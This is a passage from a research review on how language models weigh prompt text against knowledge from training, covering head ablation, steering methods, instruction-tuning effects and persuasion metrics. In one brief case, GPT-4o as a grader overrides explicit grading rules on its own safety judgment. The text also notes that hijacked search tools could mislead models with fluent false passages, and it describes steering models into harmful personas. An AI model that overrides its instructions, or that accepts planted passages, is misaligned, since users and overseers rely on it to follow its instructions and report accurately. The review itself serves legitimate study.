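With the question and the stronger attention combined, 94.0% of the true and false answers were true, but this figure excludes more than 1,300 prompts to which the model gave neither answer. False answers fell from 2,171 to 175, while true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. Suppressing "Google" often led the model to give a third answer instead of "Apple", which supports Ortu and colleagues' account of what these heads do.

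The method hardly worked in Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that clearly favored the false answer, but silencing it raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. More heads may contribute to the false answer in this model, or the logit lens may fail to identify the important ones.

### The same head can switch roles

Li and colleagues challenged the idea that heads have fixed roles. They compared prompts with no false claim, with a single false sentence and with a supporting passage. In a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters, they removed heads one at a time and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed on the capitals questions. These are the four heads whose removal most helped the in-context answer after a single sentence:

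| Head removed | In-context answer, one sentence | Memorized answer, one sentence | In-context answer, passage | Memorized answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

In Yu and colleagues' terms, all four heads are memory heads when the prompt contains one false sentence. With the passage, the last two become in-context heads, although the false answer is the same. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude from this that adjusting a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either the prompt or its stored knowledge.

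Combining helpful changes can also weaken their effect. With the false passage in the prompt, the memorized answer had a probability of 0.03. Adjusting the single best head raised it to 0.12 and adjusting the best three raised it to 0.24, but adjusting the best ten raised it only to 0.14. A head's effect depends on the information it receives from earlier layers, so changing an early head can alter what a later one does.

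Li and colleagues also built a small mathematical model in which one head handles both recall and copying. Their simplified transformer has two layers and learns two tasks, recalling a fact about a subject and copying the token that followed an earlier trigger. When a prompt supports both, the copied answer wins if:

exp(C₁) × C₃ > exp(C₂) × C₄

C₁ measures how strongly the head attends to the token that followed the trigger, and C₃ how strongly it promotes a copy of that token. C₂ measures attention to the subject, and C₄ the strength of the stored link between the subject and its answer. With C₁ = 2, C₃ = 1, C₂ = 1.5 and C₄ = 1.5, the left side is about 7.4 and the right side about 6.7, so the model copies the token. If more training on the fact raised C₄ to 1.7, the right side would be about 7.6 and the model would recall the stored answer.

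That agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that common facts are harder to override. The researchers also proved, under further simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training can produce such a head. The inequality explains how the conflict could arise, but it can't be used to predict a particular answer from a large model, because such a model has many heads and layers.

### Running the model twice

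Li and colleagues designed an intervention called JuICE (Just Run Twice) to avoid both problems. First, they test each head on four sample questions under different kinds of conflict. From the heads whose adjustment never hurts the desired answer under any of these conditions, they select about five of the most helpful. Second, they run the model once without changes, save those heads' outputs, and add scaled copies of them during a second run. The size and direction of each adjustment therefore come from a run that earlier adjustments haven't altered.

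The table gives the percentage of true answers, averaged over six kinds of fact. The pruning rows use the method from *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, with 200 samples used to choose which heads to prune.

| Model and method | No conflict | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unchanged | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma, told to answer from memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
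| Gemma, heads pruned | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma, adjusted in one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma, JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, told to answer from memory | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, heads pruned | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, adjusted in one run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

The false passage almost eliminated true answers from both models, but JuICE restored them to just below or slightly above their level without a conflict. This is strong evidence that the passage left the stored facts intact and that the network could still retrieve them. The researchers chose the heads using only questions about capitals, but the heads also worked for questions about athletes, authors and companies. Finding the right amount of scaling required additional validation data.

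JuICE also helped models follow the prompt over their stored knowledge. Across five tasks that required this, it raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% in Gemma and from 34.9% to 66.6% in Llama 2 7B. On the altered proverbs from Memo Trap, Gemma's accuracy rose from 26.5% to 74.6%. Some other gains were smaller. On one set of altered passages, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 18.5% to 35.3%.

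### Detecting and steering a conflict in code

A conflict may also leave a recognizable pattern in the residual stream as a whole. Bae and colleagues looked for one in Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used programming tasks as well as questions about capitals and Olympic winners. In the programming tasks, they first let the model solve a task, then claimed in the prompt that a Python function or operator from its solution no longer existed. A model that still uses that function or operator is relying on what it learned in training.

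One experiment used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the residual stream at the first generated token whether the answer will follow the prompt or stored knowledge. The probe did well when the training and test questions came from the same domain, especially in later layers. When it was trained on the factual questions and tested on code, its accuracy was usually close to 50%, the score for guessing. In the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, it reached 80.65% in the best layer. This is some evidence that factual questions and code share a pattern in that model, but picking the best of many layers can inflate the score.

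A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use. To test for an effect on the answers, Bae and colleagues calculated the average difference between activations with and without a conflict, kept the part that lay along the probe's direction, and added it to or subtracted it from the residual stream. This rarely changed which source the model used, with an overall success rate between 0% and 23.1%, depending on the task and model.

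For capitals in the 8-billion-parameter model, steering succeeded 20% of the time towards stored knowledge and 1% towards the prompt. The 20% was probably one prompt out of five, since the model already gave its stored answer to almost all of the others. Steering the same model's code with the direction from the factual questions succeeded 12.6% of the time. The conflict was therefore much easier to detect than to control with this method.

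### From causes to explanations

If changing a head changes the answer, the head has a causal effect on the answer to that prompt, but it may not do the same thing on other prompts. The size of the effect also depends on how the head is changed. Multiplying an output by −0.7, or an attention value by five, can put a network into a state that ordinary text never produces. Olsson and colleagues warn that removing a head can also understate its importance if another head does similar work.

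The conflict experiments by Yu, Ortu, Li, Bae and their colleagues all used models with at most 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether much larger models, or models trained to reason before answering, handle such conflicts the same way.

These experiments also mostly test cases where copying and recall conflict, so they don't explain the capital swap. After "Canada's capital is Berlin and Germany's capital is", both copying and recall favor "Berlin", so the right answer, "Ottawa", would have to come from some other process.

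A network could use the heads that Ortu and colleagues found as a shortcut, to avoid repeating a city from the prompt. A head that attends to "Berlin" and lowers its score could leave "Ottawa" as the most likely capital. Researchers could test this by ablating such heads in a model that usually gets the swap right, then comparing its accuracy on the original prompt and on the "If we switch" control, which names no city. If ablation lowered accuracy only on the original prompt, the model had probably been taking the shortcut there. If accuracy stayed high on both, the answer would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

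## How do instruction training and the kind of task change the balance?

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that models relied more on the prompt at the start of instruction tuning, then less as tuning continued. Instruction tuning trains a base model on instructions paired with good responses. It should make the model rely more on the prompt, because many of the instructions come with text the model needs, such as an itinerary with a question about the cost of the trip.

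### Reliance on the prompt rises and then falls

The researchers tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three public collections of instructions (TULU, Alpaca and UltraChat) for up to two passes through the data. Every 50 steps, they tested the models on passages that contradict well-known facts. In one passage, an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul, and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. In another, Enrico Fermi paints the *Mona Lisa*. An answer counted as following the prompt if it contained "Herat" for the first passage or "Enrico Fermi" for the second. A third kind of test used the altered quotations from Memo Trap.

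Llama 2 7B followed the prompt about 30% of the time before tuning on TULU, 60% early in tuning, and around 35% later. On the passages about invented world events, the rate rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Goyal and colleagues call this pattern context-parametric inversion and found it in all three models with all three collections. Telling the model to answer only from the input did not prevent the decline.

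Meanwhile, the average score on four standard tests of mathematics, factual knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would miss the decline. Reliance on the prompt often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the training data, so overfitting to repeated examples is an unlikely cause. In the Llama example, most of the early gain disappeared, but the final 35% was still slightly above the base model's level.

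### Examples that don't need their context

One possible cause of the decline is that tuning teaches the model more facts that contradict the test passages. To check this, the researchers removed the Alpaca examples that named countries or capitals, about 5% of the data, and tested Llama 2 7B on false capitals. The decline remained, as it did when they kept only the examples that came with input text, around 30% of Alpaca. Tuning on a reading-comprehension dataset also produced the decline, even though every passage in that dataset contains the answer word for word.

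The decline in reliance on the prompt depended on whether the model needed the text in its training examples. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, a model can learn which instrument she played only by reading it. If the passage says the same of Einstein, the model can answer from memory. The researchers tested how well the model predicted each response without the text, then removed the 25% of examples with the most predictable responses. When the model was trained on the rest, its reliance on the prompt barely fell. The set of examples with input text was smaller but still produced the decline, so the amount of data alone can't explain the difference.

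The proposed explanation is that different examples drive training at different stages. An example's loss is −log P(right answer), and examples with a high loss usually change the weights most. Suppose a base model gives "violin" a probability of 0.02 for Emmy and 0.60 for Einstein. The losses are 3.9 and 0.5, so the Emmy example has more influence and trains the model to use the passage. After some training, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.80, and the losses are 0.05 and 0.22. The Einstein example now has the higher loss, and the model can reduce it by recalling what it learned about Einstein earlier. The model then also relies more on recall when a passage contradicts a stored fact.

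Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a transformer with one layer. For a prompt that contradicts a stored fact, let

M = P(in-context answer) / [P(in-context answer) + P(memorized answer)]

Under their assumptions, M rises in the first training step and falls in the second. The assumptions include a suitable step size and at least as many examples that need the passage as examples that don't. Two steps in a one-layer network are much simpler than real tuning. Attention to the passage in Llama 2 7B also rose and then fell, as the theory predicts, but the researchers don't claim this caused the change in answers.

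Two other papers link the balance to the training examples. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction collections depended on text from the user. It marked those examples with a special token in training, and models then used the user's text better when the prompt included the token. According to *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, models trained on examples with supporting text rely more on that text, and they store and use less parametric knowledge.

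The mix of examples used in instruction tuning and the point at which tuning stopped might therefore help explain why post-training lowered the share of memorized answers in Qwen3 but raised it in Ministral-3 Instruct. No one has tested this explanation on those models, and instruction tuning is only one part of post-training.

Adding false passages to the tuning data helped only with similar tests. When Goyal and colleagues added a set of altered passages one-tenth the size of Alpaca, the model followed false biographies more often but did no better on Memo Trap. Its accuracy on ordinary reading comprehension fell from 76% to 62%, probably because the new examples trained the model away from answers that agree with known facts. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on supplied text made its answers more faithful to the text but lowered its instruction-following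 score by 37.9%.

### Training with arbitrary labels

Instruction tuning also made PaLM models worse at following flipped labels. Jerry Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, suggested a cause much like the Einstein example. If a training prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative and then shows labelled reviews, a model can do the task from the question alone, without learning from the examples.

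Symbol tuning trains a model on prompts that omit the question and replace the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as "Foo" and "Bar", so only the examples show what each label means. The researchers built the training prompts from 22 datasets, with two to ten examples per label and symbols from a pool of about 30,000. They applied the method to Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, and tested the resulting model on datasets that had not been used in either instruction tuning or symbol tuning.

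Symbol tuning raised the accuracy of instruction-tuned models on flipped labels by 26.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the 540-billion one, although the training included no flipped labels. This restored an ability that instruction tuning had weakened, bringing the models back to about the level of the base models or slightly above. The override was still not reliable, because the instruction-tuned models had started far below 50%. After symbol tuning, the models clearly beat chance on some datasets, but their average accuracy was not significantly above 50%.

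The next table shows average percent accuracy on eleven tasks with ordinary or unrelated labels, before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model | Ordinary labels, with instructions | Unrelated labels, no instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

The smallest model got worse at tasks with ordinary labels, and Wei and colleagues think overfitting may have overridden some of its useful prior knowledge. The larger models improved on both kinds of task. The benefit also spread further than that of the false passages. Symbol tuning used only labelling tasks, but it raised the smallest model's score on simple list operations, such as removing the last item, by 18.2 points.

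### Why two well-known studies disagree

The passage in the prompt can matter as much as the model's training. Longpre and colleagues found that models often kept their stored answers when a passage contradicted them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models readily accepted a false passage if it was coherent and convincing. According to Jeripity Venkata, 47% of answers came from memory in the earlier study, and 96% came from the passage in the later one.

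The 47% is a poor summary of the earlier study because the main results vary widely by dataset and don't include such an average. A model trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, returned to its original answer up to 20% of the time. One trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time.

The two designs differ in more than the wording of the passage.

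| | Longpre and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | T5 and RoBERTa, fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage | Eight general models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Check for a stored answer | The model answers correctly with the original passage | The model answers with no passage, and gives the same answer when shown its own supporting text |
| False passage | A real passage with the answer replaced | A new passage that ChatGPT wrote to support the false answer |
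| Reply | Free text | A choice of the stored answer, the false answer or "Uncertain" |

Many of the stored answers in the earlier study came from the fine-tuning. In one T5 model, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning data, 27.1% on new questions whose answers appeared in that data, and 1.5% on new questions with new answers. The ratio also rose when the search system supplied less relevant passages during fine-tuning, and it fell when every passage contained the answer. This fits Goyal and colleagues' account, because fine-tuning does little to teach a model to use passages that don't help it answer.

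Longpre and colleagues also removed most of the memorization by adding altered passages to the fine-tuning data, which reduced the ratio to 2.6% or less on every set of questions. Accuracy on unaltered passages rose by 7.1 points for new questions with new answers and by 4.4 points on NewsQA. Goyal and colleagues later found a loss of reading accuracy with Alpaca, so this benefit doesn't carry over to every model and dataset.

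Xie and colleagues chose stored answers that should be hard to override. They asked each model for its answer and a supporting passage, then gave the passage back to the model as evidence. If the answer changed, they dropped the question, which happened for 2.3% to 16.6% of questions in their main dataset. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer.

Their study provides the most useful comparison because they tried both kinds of false passage on the same models. When they replaced only names, the models tended to keep their stored answers. One altered text called London the capital of the USA and said that it had the Washington Monument, but ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", possibly because of the monument. The models were far more likely to accept a false answer when ChatGPT had written a whole passage to support it. The difference between the two studies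 therefore can't be due only to their models.

Coherence may not be the whole explanation, because the generated passages also include evidence for their answers. One names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the government's website and the royal palace. Goyal and colleagues add that the answer usually appears near the beginning of these passages, where it is easy to find. The experiment shows that a fluent supporting passage is more persuasive than a changed name, but not which of its features matters most.

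Fluent passages also had much less effect when Xie and colleagues supplied evidence for both answers. The models then tended to keep the answer they had learned in training.

### The same conflict in different tasks

These studies measured how often a model follows the passage, as if it always should. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) used the same conflicts in several tasks, including some where the model should ignore the passage.

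They began with questions that have at least two defensible answers in existing datasets. They asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. This produced a separate test for each model, with 177 questions for OLMo 2 7B and 7,250 for GPT-5.2.

For example, one question asks for the most common occupation in Kodimunai, a village in India. If the model's answer is fishing, a passage about fishing agrees with it. A real passage about residents who work in IT, medicine and trading provides a plausible contradiction. GPT-4o also wrote an implausible contradiction for each question. The model then had to do one of these tasks:

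- copy the sentence that answers the question;
- answer only from the passage;
- ignore the passage and answer from its own belief;
- combine the passage with its own knowledge and report both answers;
- read two conflicting passages and report both answers.

Conflict between the passage and what the models had learned had little effect on copying, but it lowered scores both when the models had to answer from the passage and when they had to ignore it. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% if it contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% if it contradicted it implausibly. The explicit instruction was therefore not enough to make the model reliably give its learned answer when the passage offered a believable alternative.

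In GPT-5.2's 33.7% score, "correct" means the answer that the model accepted earlier, and the plausible alternative is another real answer from the datasets. The fall to that score therefore doesn't mean that the model gave false answers to two-thirds of the questions. Someone who reads a credible article about Kodimunai may change their mind, and "your own belief" could then mean the new belief. The result shows that the passage changed the answer despite the instruction, but it is weak evidence that the model abandons well-established facts.

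The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for three open models. The fourth column gives the results when the researchers added an explanation of why the contradictory answer was right.

| Model and task | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | With explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, use the passage | 65.3 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 38.2 |
| Mistral 7B, use own belief | 62.6 | 18.4 | 6.4 | 51.4 |
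| Qwen2.5 7B, use the passage | 78.8 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, use own belief | 82.8 | 48.5 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, use the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, use own belief | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |

The explanation helped every model on tasks where the passage was supposed to override what the model had learned in training, and hurt every model on tasks where it wasn't. With Qwen2.5 14B, it almost eliminated the difference between agreeing and contradictory passages on the first kind of task, but left only 4.1% of answers correct on the second. Making a model rely more on the prompt therefore improves its answers only on some tasks.

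### A framework with three situations

Jeripity Venkata proposes that studies disagree because they compare different situations. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* predicts which factor should matter most in each.

| Situation | Factor that should matter most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees only a document and a question | Quality of the document | Four models followed the document at least 94% of the time, but its quality did not vary |
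| The model has already given its own answer | How familiar the fact is | All five models switched less often on better-known facts, though the evidence for Gemini is weak |
| The instruction names the source to use | The source that it names | Models followed the document about 100% of the time or 6% to 71%, depending on the instruction |

Under the framework, Longpre's and Xie's single-passage experiments both belong to the first situation, and their results differ because of the quality of the passage. The new experiments didn't test that explanation, since every document was one assertive sentence. Xie's comparison of the two kinds of passage is better evidence for it. The framework also predicts that the subject's familiarity should matter little in this situation. This was true of four models, but Llama 4 Maverick followed the document 94.7% of the time on the least popular third of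 subjects and 72.0% on the most popular third.

For the second situation, Jeripity Venkata related the odds of switching to the false answer to the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views:

log [P(switch) / P(keep)] = a + β × log(page views + 1)

The estimates of β ran from −0.38 to −0.50, so each unit on the logarithmic scale lowered the odds of switching by 31% to 40%. If a model switches 90% of the time, a 31% reduction in the odds lowers the rate to about 86%. Over the whole range of popularity, Llama's switching rate fell from 84.6% for the least popular subjects to 53.8% for the most popular. For Gemini, the effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis treated answers that matched neither source as a separate category.

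This is good evidence that familiarity matters after a model has given an answer. It is weaker evidence that familiarity matters because the model has answered, since the message with the false sentence also began with "New source disagrees." Those words were absent when the model saw only a document, and they may have made the model more cautious. A control with those words but no earlier answer would separate their effect from the effect of answering first.

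The test of instructions produced the largest effect. Familiarity still mattered when the models were told to use what they had learned in training. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document for 11.8% of the least popular subjects and none of the most popular. Models could be expected to use a source more when the prompt names it, so how poorly some of them followed the instructions is more informative.

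GPT-5.5 followed the document only 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge, which seems to conflict with the sharp fall in GPT-5.2's score in *Task Matters*. However, the tests differed in more than the model. The instruction to GPT-5.5 warned that the document might contain errors. The false answers in the document were also random substitutes, and some were absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. GPT-5.2 had to ignore real alternative answers in real passages. Both results fit the view that models ignore a document more readily when there are signs that it is unreliable.

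The framework helps identify which experiments are comparable, but it explains most of the older results after the fact. One contradiction it resolves is between a paper attributed to Augenstein and one by Xie and colleagues. The reference for the first has the second paper's identifier, so the contradiction seems to be between two findings of one study. The new questions were mostly about films and books, and the framework has not yet predicted results on other subjects.

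### Wording that increases reliance on the prompt

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways to make models follow altered passages without further training, including asking for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The table gives the memorization ratio, in percent, for reading questions and for relation extraction, in which the model identifies how two names in a passage are related. A lower ratio means the model relied more on the passage.

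| Prompt | text-davinci-003, reading | Llama 2 7B Chat, reading | text-davinci-003, relations | Llama 2 7B Chat, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2 | 44.6 | 22.5 | 81.6 |
| "based on the given text" added | 16.6 | 26.4 | 24.6 | 83.5 |
| "in Bob's opinion" | 11.0 | 16.4 | 20.5 | 75.4 |
| Bob's opinion and an instruction to read the passage | 9.1 | 15.1 | 15.9 | 72.8 |
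| Demonstrations with true passages | 53.3 | 41.1 | 20.6 | 69.4 |
| Demonstrations with altered passages | 7.0 | 8.4 | 14.8 | 16.2 |
| Altered demonstrations, Bob's opinion and an instruction | 3.0 | 5.2 | 11.6 | 15.5 |

Bob's opinion made a large difference to the reading questions but little to the relations. Demonstrations with altered passages were the only method that greatly helped Llama 2 with relations. They show the model that it should follow the passage even when the passage is false. Demonstrations with true passages don't show this, since an answer from memory would fit them equally well. The Einstein example in training has the same weakness.

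These methods also helped text-davinci-003 decline to answer when the passage lacked the answer, so they don't simply make a model repeat whatever is in the passage. When Zhou and colleagues gave it such passages and allowed it to decline, it correctly did so 30.6% of the time with the plain prompt and 87.8% with Bob's opinion and the instruction.

Sun and colleagues also tested a cruder method, repeating the contradictory passage without adding evidence until it was about as long as the version with an explanation. Repetition improved answers when the models were supposed to use the passage, and it moved them away from their original answers less than the explanation did. But when the models had to report both answers from two conflicting passages, repetition reversed their typical error. Among the mistakes, the share that gave only the model's original answer fell from 37.4% to 14.6%, while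 the share that gave only the repeated answer rose from 23.1% to 48.1%.

### When following the prompt is wrong

If the user wants to know what is true, a model that follows a false passage gives a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues warn that a faulty or hijacked search tool could mislead a model in this way. The danger is greatest with fluent false passages, which the models in their study accepted most readily.

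Some resistance to the prompt is useful. Longpre and colleagues tested passages altered to give the wrong type of answer, such as a person's name in place of a date. On questions like those from training, when the altered passage gave text instead of a number or date, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time. The researchers see this as partial, perhaps accidental, protection against obvious misinformation. Training a model always to trust its passages could remove that protection.

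On a disputed question, giving either answer alone can be wrong. If one source says that most people in Kodimunai fish and another describes them as professionals, a good reply reports the disagreement. A model that always follows the latest passage or always keeps its original answer will fail to do this.

Stored knowledge can also interfere when a model grades answers. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade answers against a reference and told it not to check facts. One question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer being graded also said yes, but it repeated advice from a false passage to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o broke the grading rules by marking this answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Pointing out the danger would have been the right response if a patient had asked the question.

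## Can the weight of the prompt against training be expressed as a number?

How often a model follows a prompt depends on how strongly training favors the stored answer and how strongly the prompt favors a different one. A Bayesian account separates these two effects, which a single percentage combines. In this account, training sets the odds between the two answers before the model reads the prompt, and the prompt supplies evidence that changes those odds.

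### Prior odds and evidence

For a stored answer and a rival that the prompt supports, Bayes' theorem gives

log [P(rival | prompt) / P(stored | prompt)] = log [P(rival) / P(stored)] + log [P(prompt | rival) / P(prompt | stored)]

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, which come from training. The second is the evidence, meaning how much more probable the prompt would be if the rival were the right answer. The two terms add because they are logarithms of quantities that Bayes' rule multiplies.

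Suppose training favors the stored answer over a rival answer by 100 to 1, and each demonstration multiplies the rival's odds by 3. After five demonstrations, the rival's odds are 3⁵/100, or 2.43, and its probability is 2.43/3.43, about 71%.

| Demonstrations | Rival's odds | Log-odds | Rival's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.03 | −3.51 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.09 | −2.41 | 8% |
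| 3 | 0.27 | −1.31 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.81 | −0.21 | 45% |
| 5 | 2.43 | +0.89 | 71% |
| 6 | 7.29 | +1.99 | 88% |
| 7 | 21.87 | +3.09 | 96% |
| 8 | 65.61 | +4.18 | 98% |

Every demonstration adds the same 1.10 to the log-odds, but the probability of the rival answer follows an S-shaped curve. The first demonstration raises it by 2 percentage points, the fifth by 26 and the eighth by less than 3. Under greedy decoding, the change looks even more sudden, because the model gives the stored answer after each of the first four demonstrations and the rival answer after the fifth.

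One score isn't enough to work out both the starting odds and how much each demonstration changes them. A model that starts at 10 to 1 against the rival answer and multiplies the rival's odds by only 1.9 with each demonstration also reaches 71% after five. Distinguishing the two models requires a baseline without demonstrations.

### A formula for examples and steering

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* fitted an equation of this kind to five personas that models rarely adopt on their own: a psychopathic one, a Machiavellian one, a narcissistic one, one that rejects morality and one that sees no meaning in life. For each persona, it used 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The persona's answer is "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the rest, so a model that always agreed would match it only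 half of the time.

The researchers put between 0 and 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. They also steered the models by adding a vector to one layer, the average difference in activations between answers that match the persona and answers that don't. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona's answer is

log-odds = b + γN^(1 − α) + a × m

Here *b* is the prior log-odds, *N* the number of examples, γ the strength of their evidence, *m* the size of the steering vector and *a* its effect. The exponent can make each added example count for less than the one before. If α is 0, every example counts in full, as in the table above. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of *N*, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. With the same starting odds and the same first example, the rival answer would overtake the stored answer at the 18th example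 instead of the fifth.

Because the terms add, steering should shift the learning curve without changing the strength of the examples. In the version with α at 0.5, a vector that multiplied the rival's odds by 10 would cut the number of examples needed from 18 to 5. The formula can predict where a small change in the prompt or the vector will cause a large change in behaviour.

The researchers tested the formula on steering strengths that they had left out of the fitting, and its predictions were close in all three models. The correlation between the formula's predictions and the models' probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For the number of examples at which the persona took over, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

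However, they did not leave out whole personas. Each combination of model and persona has its own four parameters, for 60 parameters in total, so the results don't show that a value measured on one task carries over to another. They also chose personas that the models could learn almost perfectly within 128 examples, which excludes tasks where learning stalls. They fitted the formula to averages over 100 random prompts, which it describes better than single prompts. Very strong steering broke the pattern, driving the answers towards 50% even after many examples.

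### How far a context moves an answer

Other researchers measure the movement directly, without assuming a formula for how evidence accumulates. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* defined a persuasion score for a context, meaning any text placed before the question:

persuasion = Σ P(answer | context, question) × log [P(answer | context, question) / P(answer | question)]

The sum runs over all possible answers. If the context doesn't change their probabilities, the score is 0. Suppose a model asked for Poland's capital gives Warsaw a probability of 0.90, London 0.02 and all other answers together 0.08. Adding a false sentence to the prompt changes these to 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, so the persuasion score is about 1.69 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

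The susceptibility score averages the persuasion score over many contexts for the same question. It measures how easily text in general can change a model's answer about Poland, for example, while the persuasion score measures the effect of one particular text. The researchers used 600 contexts for each kind of question and compared six sizes of Pythia. At every size, contexts that mentioned the subject of the question were significantly more persuasive than those that didn't for at least 95% of the kinds of open question.

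A high persuasion score doesn't mean that the prompt has overridden the stored answer, because the score measures how much the context shifts the model's probabilities, not which answer they shift toward. A context that raised the probability of Warsaw, the stored answer, from 50% to nearly 100% would score about 0.69, even though it made London less likely. Contexts that led Pythia-6.9B to give the in-context answer scored significantly higher than those that left its original answer in place, but only for 59% of the kinds of open question and 34% of the kinds of yes-or-no question.

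*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing direction with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how much closer a context brings the model to a chosen answer. The simplest version is the rise in that answer's probability, so the false sentence about Poland scores 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 towards London. Another version gives partial credit for answers close to the target, so moving a film rating from 2 to 8 earns most of the credit for a target of 9.

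They used that version to test how evidence accumulates. Qwen-2.5-7B rated films from 0 to 9 after reading up to ten reviews. Adding more positive reviews increased their effect only slightly, and adding more negative ones made almost no difference. This is consistent with the Bayesian account, because ten mildly positive reviews are good evidence for a mildly positive rating, not for a 9. The effect of position is harder to reconcile with that account. A single negative review among nine positive ones had more influence at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle, although the order didn't change the information in the reviews.

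Augenstein reports that, on these scores, false contexts shifted answers about unchanging facts more than answers about changing or disputed ones. This is surprising because the training text contains several versions of facts that change over time, which should make them easier to override. The way the scores are calculated may explain part of the result. If a model already gives the new answer a probability of 30%, a rise to 90% adds much less to the persuasion score than a rise from 0.1% would. Even so, the finding is a reason not to treat susceptibility as a simple measure of how weakly a model learned a fact.

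### When a likely word displaces the right one

Prior odds can affect an answer even when the prompt allows only one correct answer. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to decode words in which every letter had been moved one place along the alphabet. Given "jogjefm", the model listed all seven letters of "infidel" correctly but then wrote "infield", a more common word.

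The same tendency appeared in two other tasks. When counting identical letters in a row, the model did well if the answer was a multiple of ten and failed for most other lengths. When forming acronyms from first letters, it did better if the result was a common word. An ideal Bayesian reader would not make these mistakes, because the letters rule out every answer but one, and no prior can outweigh that.

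The researchers then tried to reduce the influence of the prior. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Told not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2 | 34.5 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuned, whole model | 37.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Fine-tuned, best single layer | 72.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

The added instruction more than tripled accuracy on two of the tasks, even though it contains no information about the length of a row or the letters of a word. In Bayesian terms, it changed how much the prior counted without adding evidence for the right answer. But it barely helped with the cipher.

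Fine-tuning worked better, and none of the test answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model couldn't have memorized them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the information it needed and that its prior caused the errors. The large gains from the instruction support this for counting and acronyms. For the cipher, most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning on thousands of examples, which could also have taught the model to do the task better. But fine-tuning helped much less with multiplication and with writing a given number of letters, where no answer is common in ordinary text.

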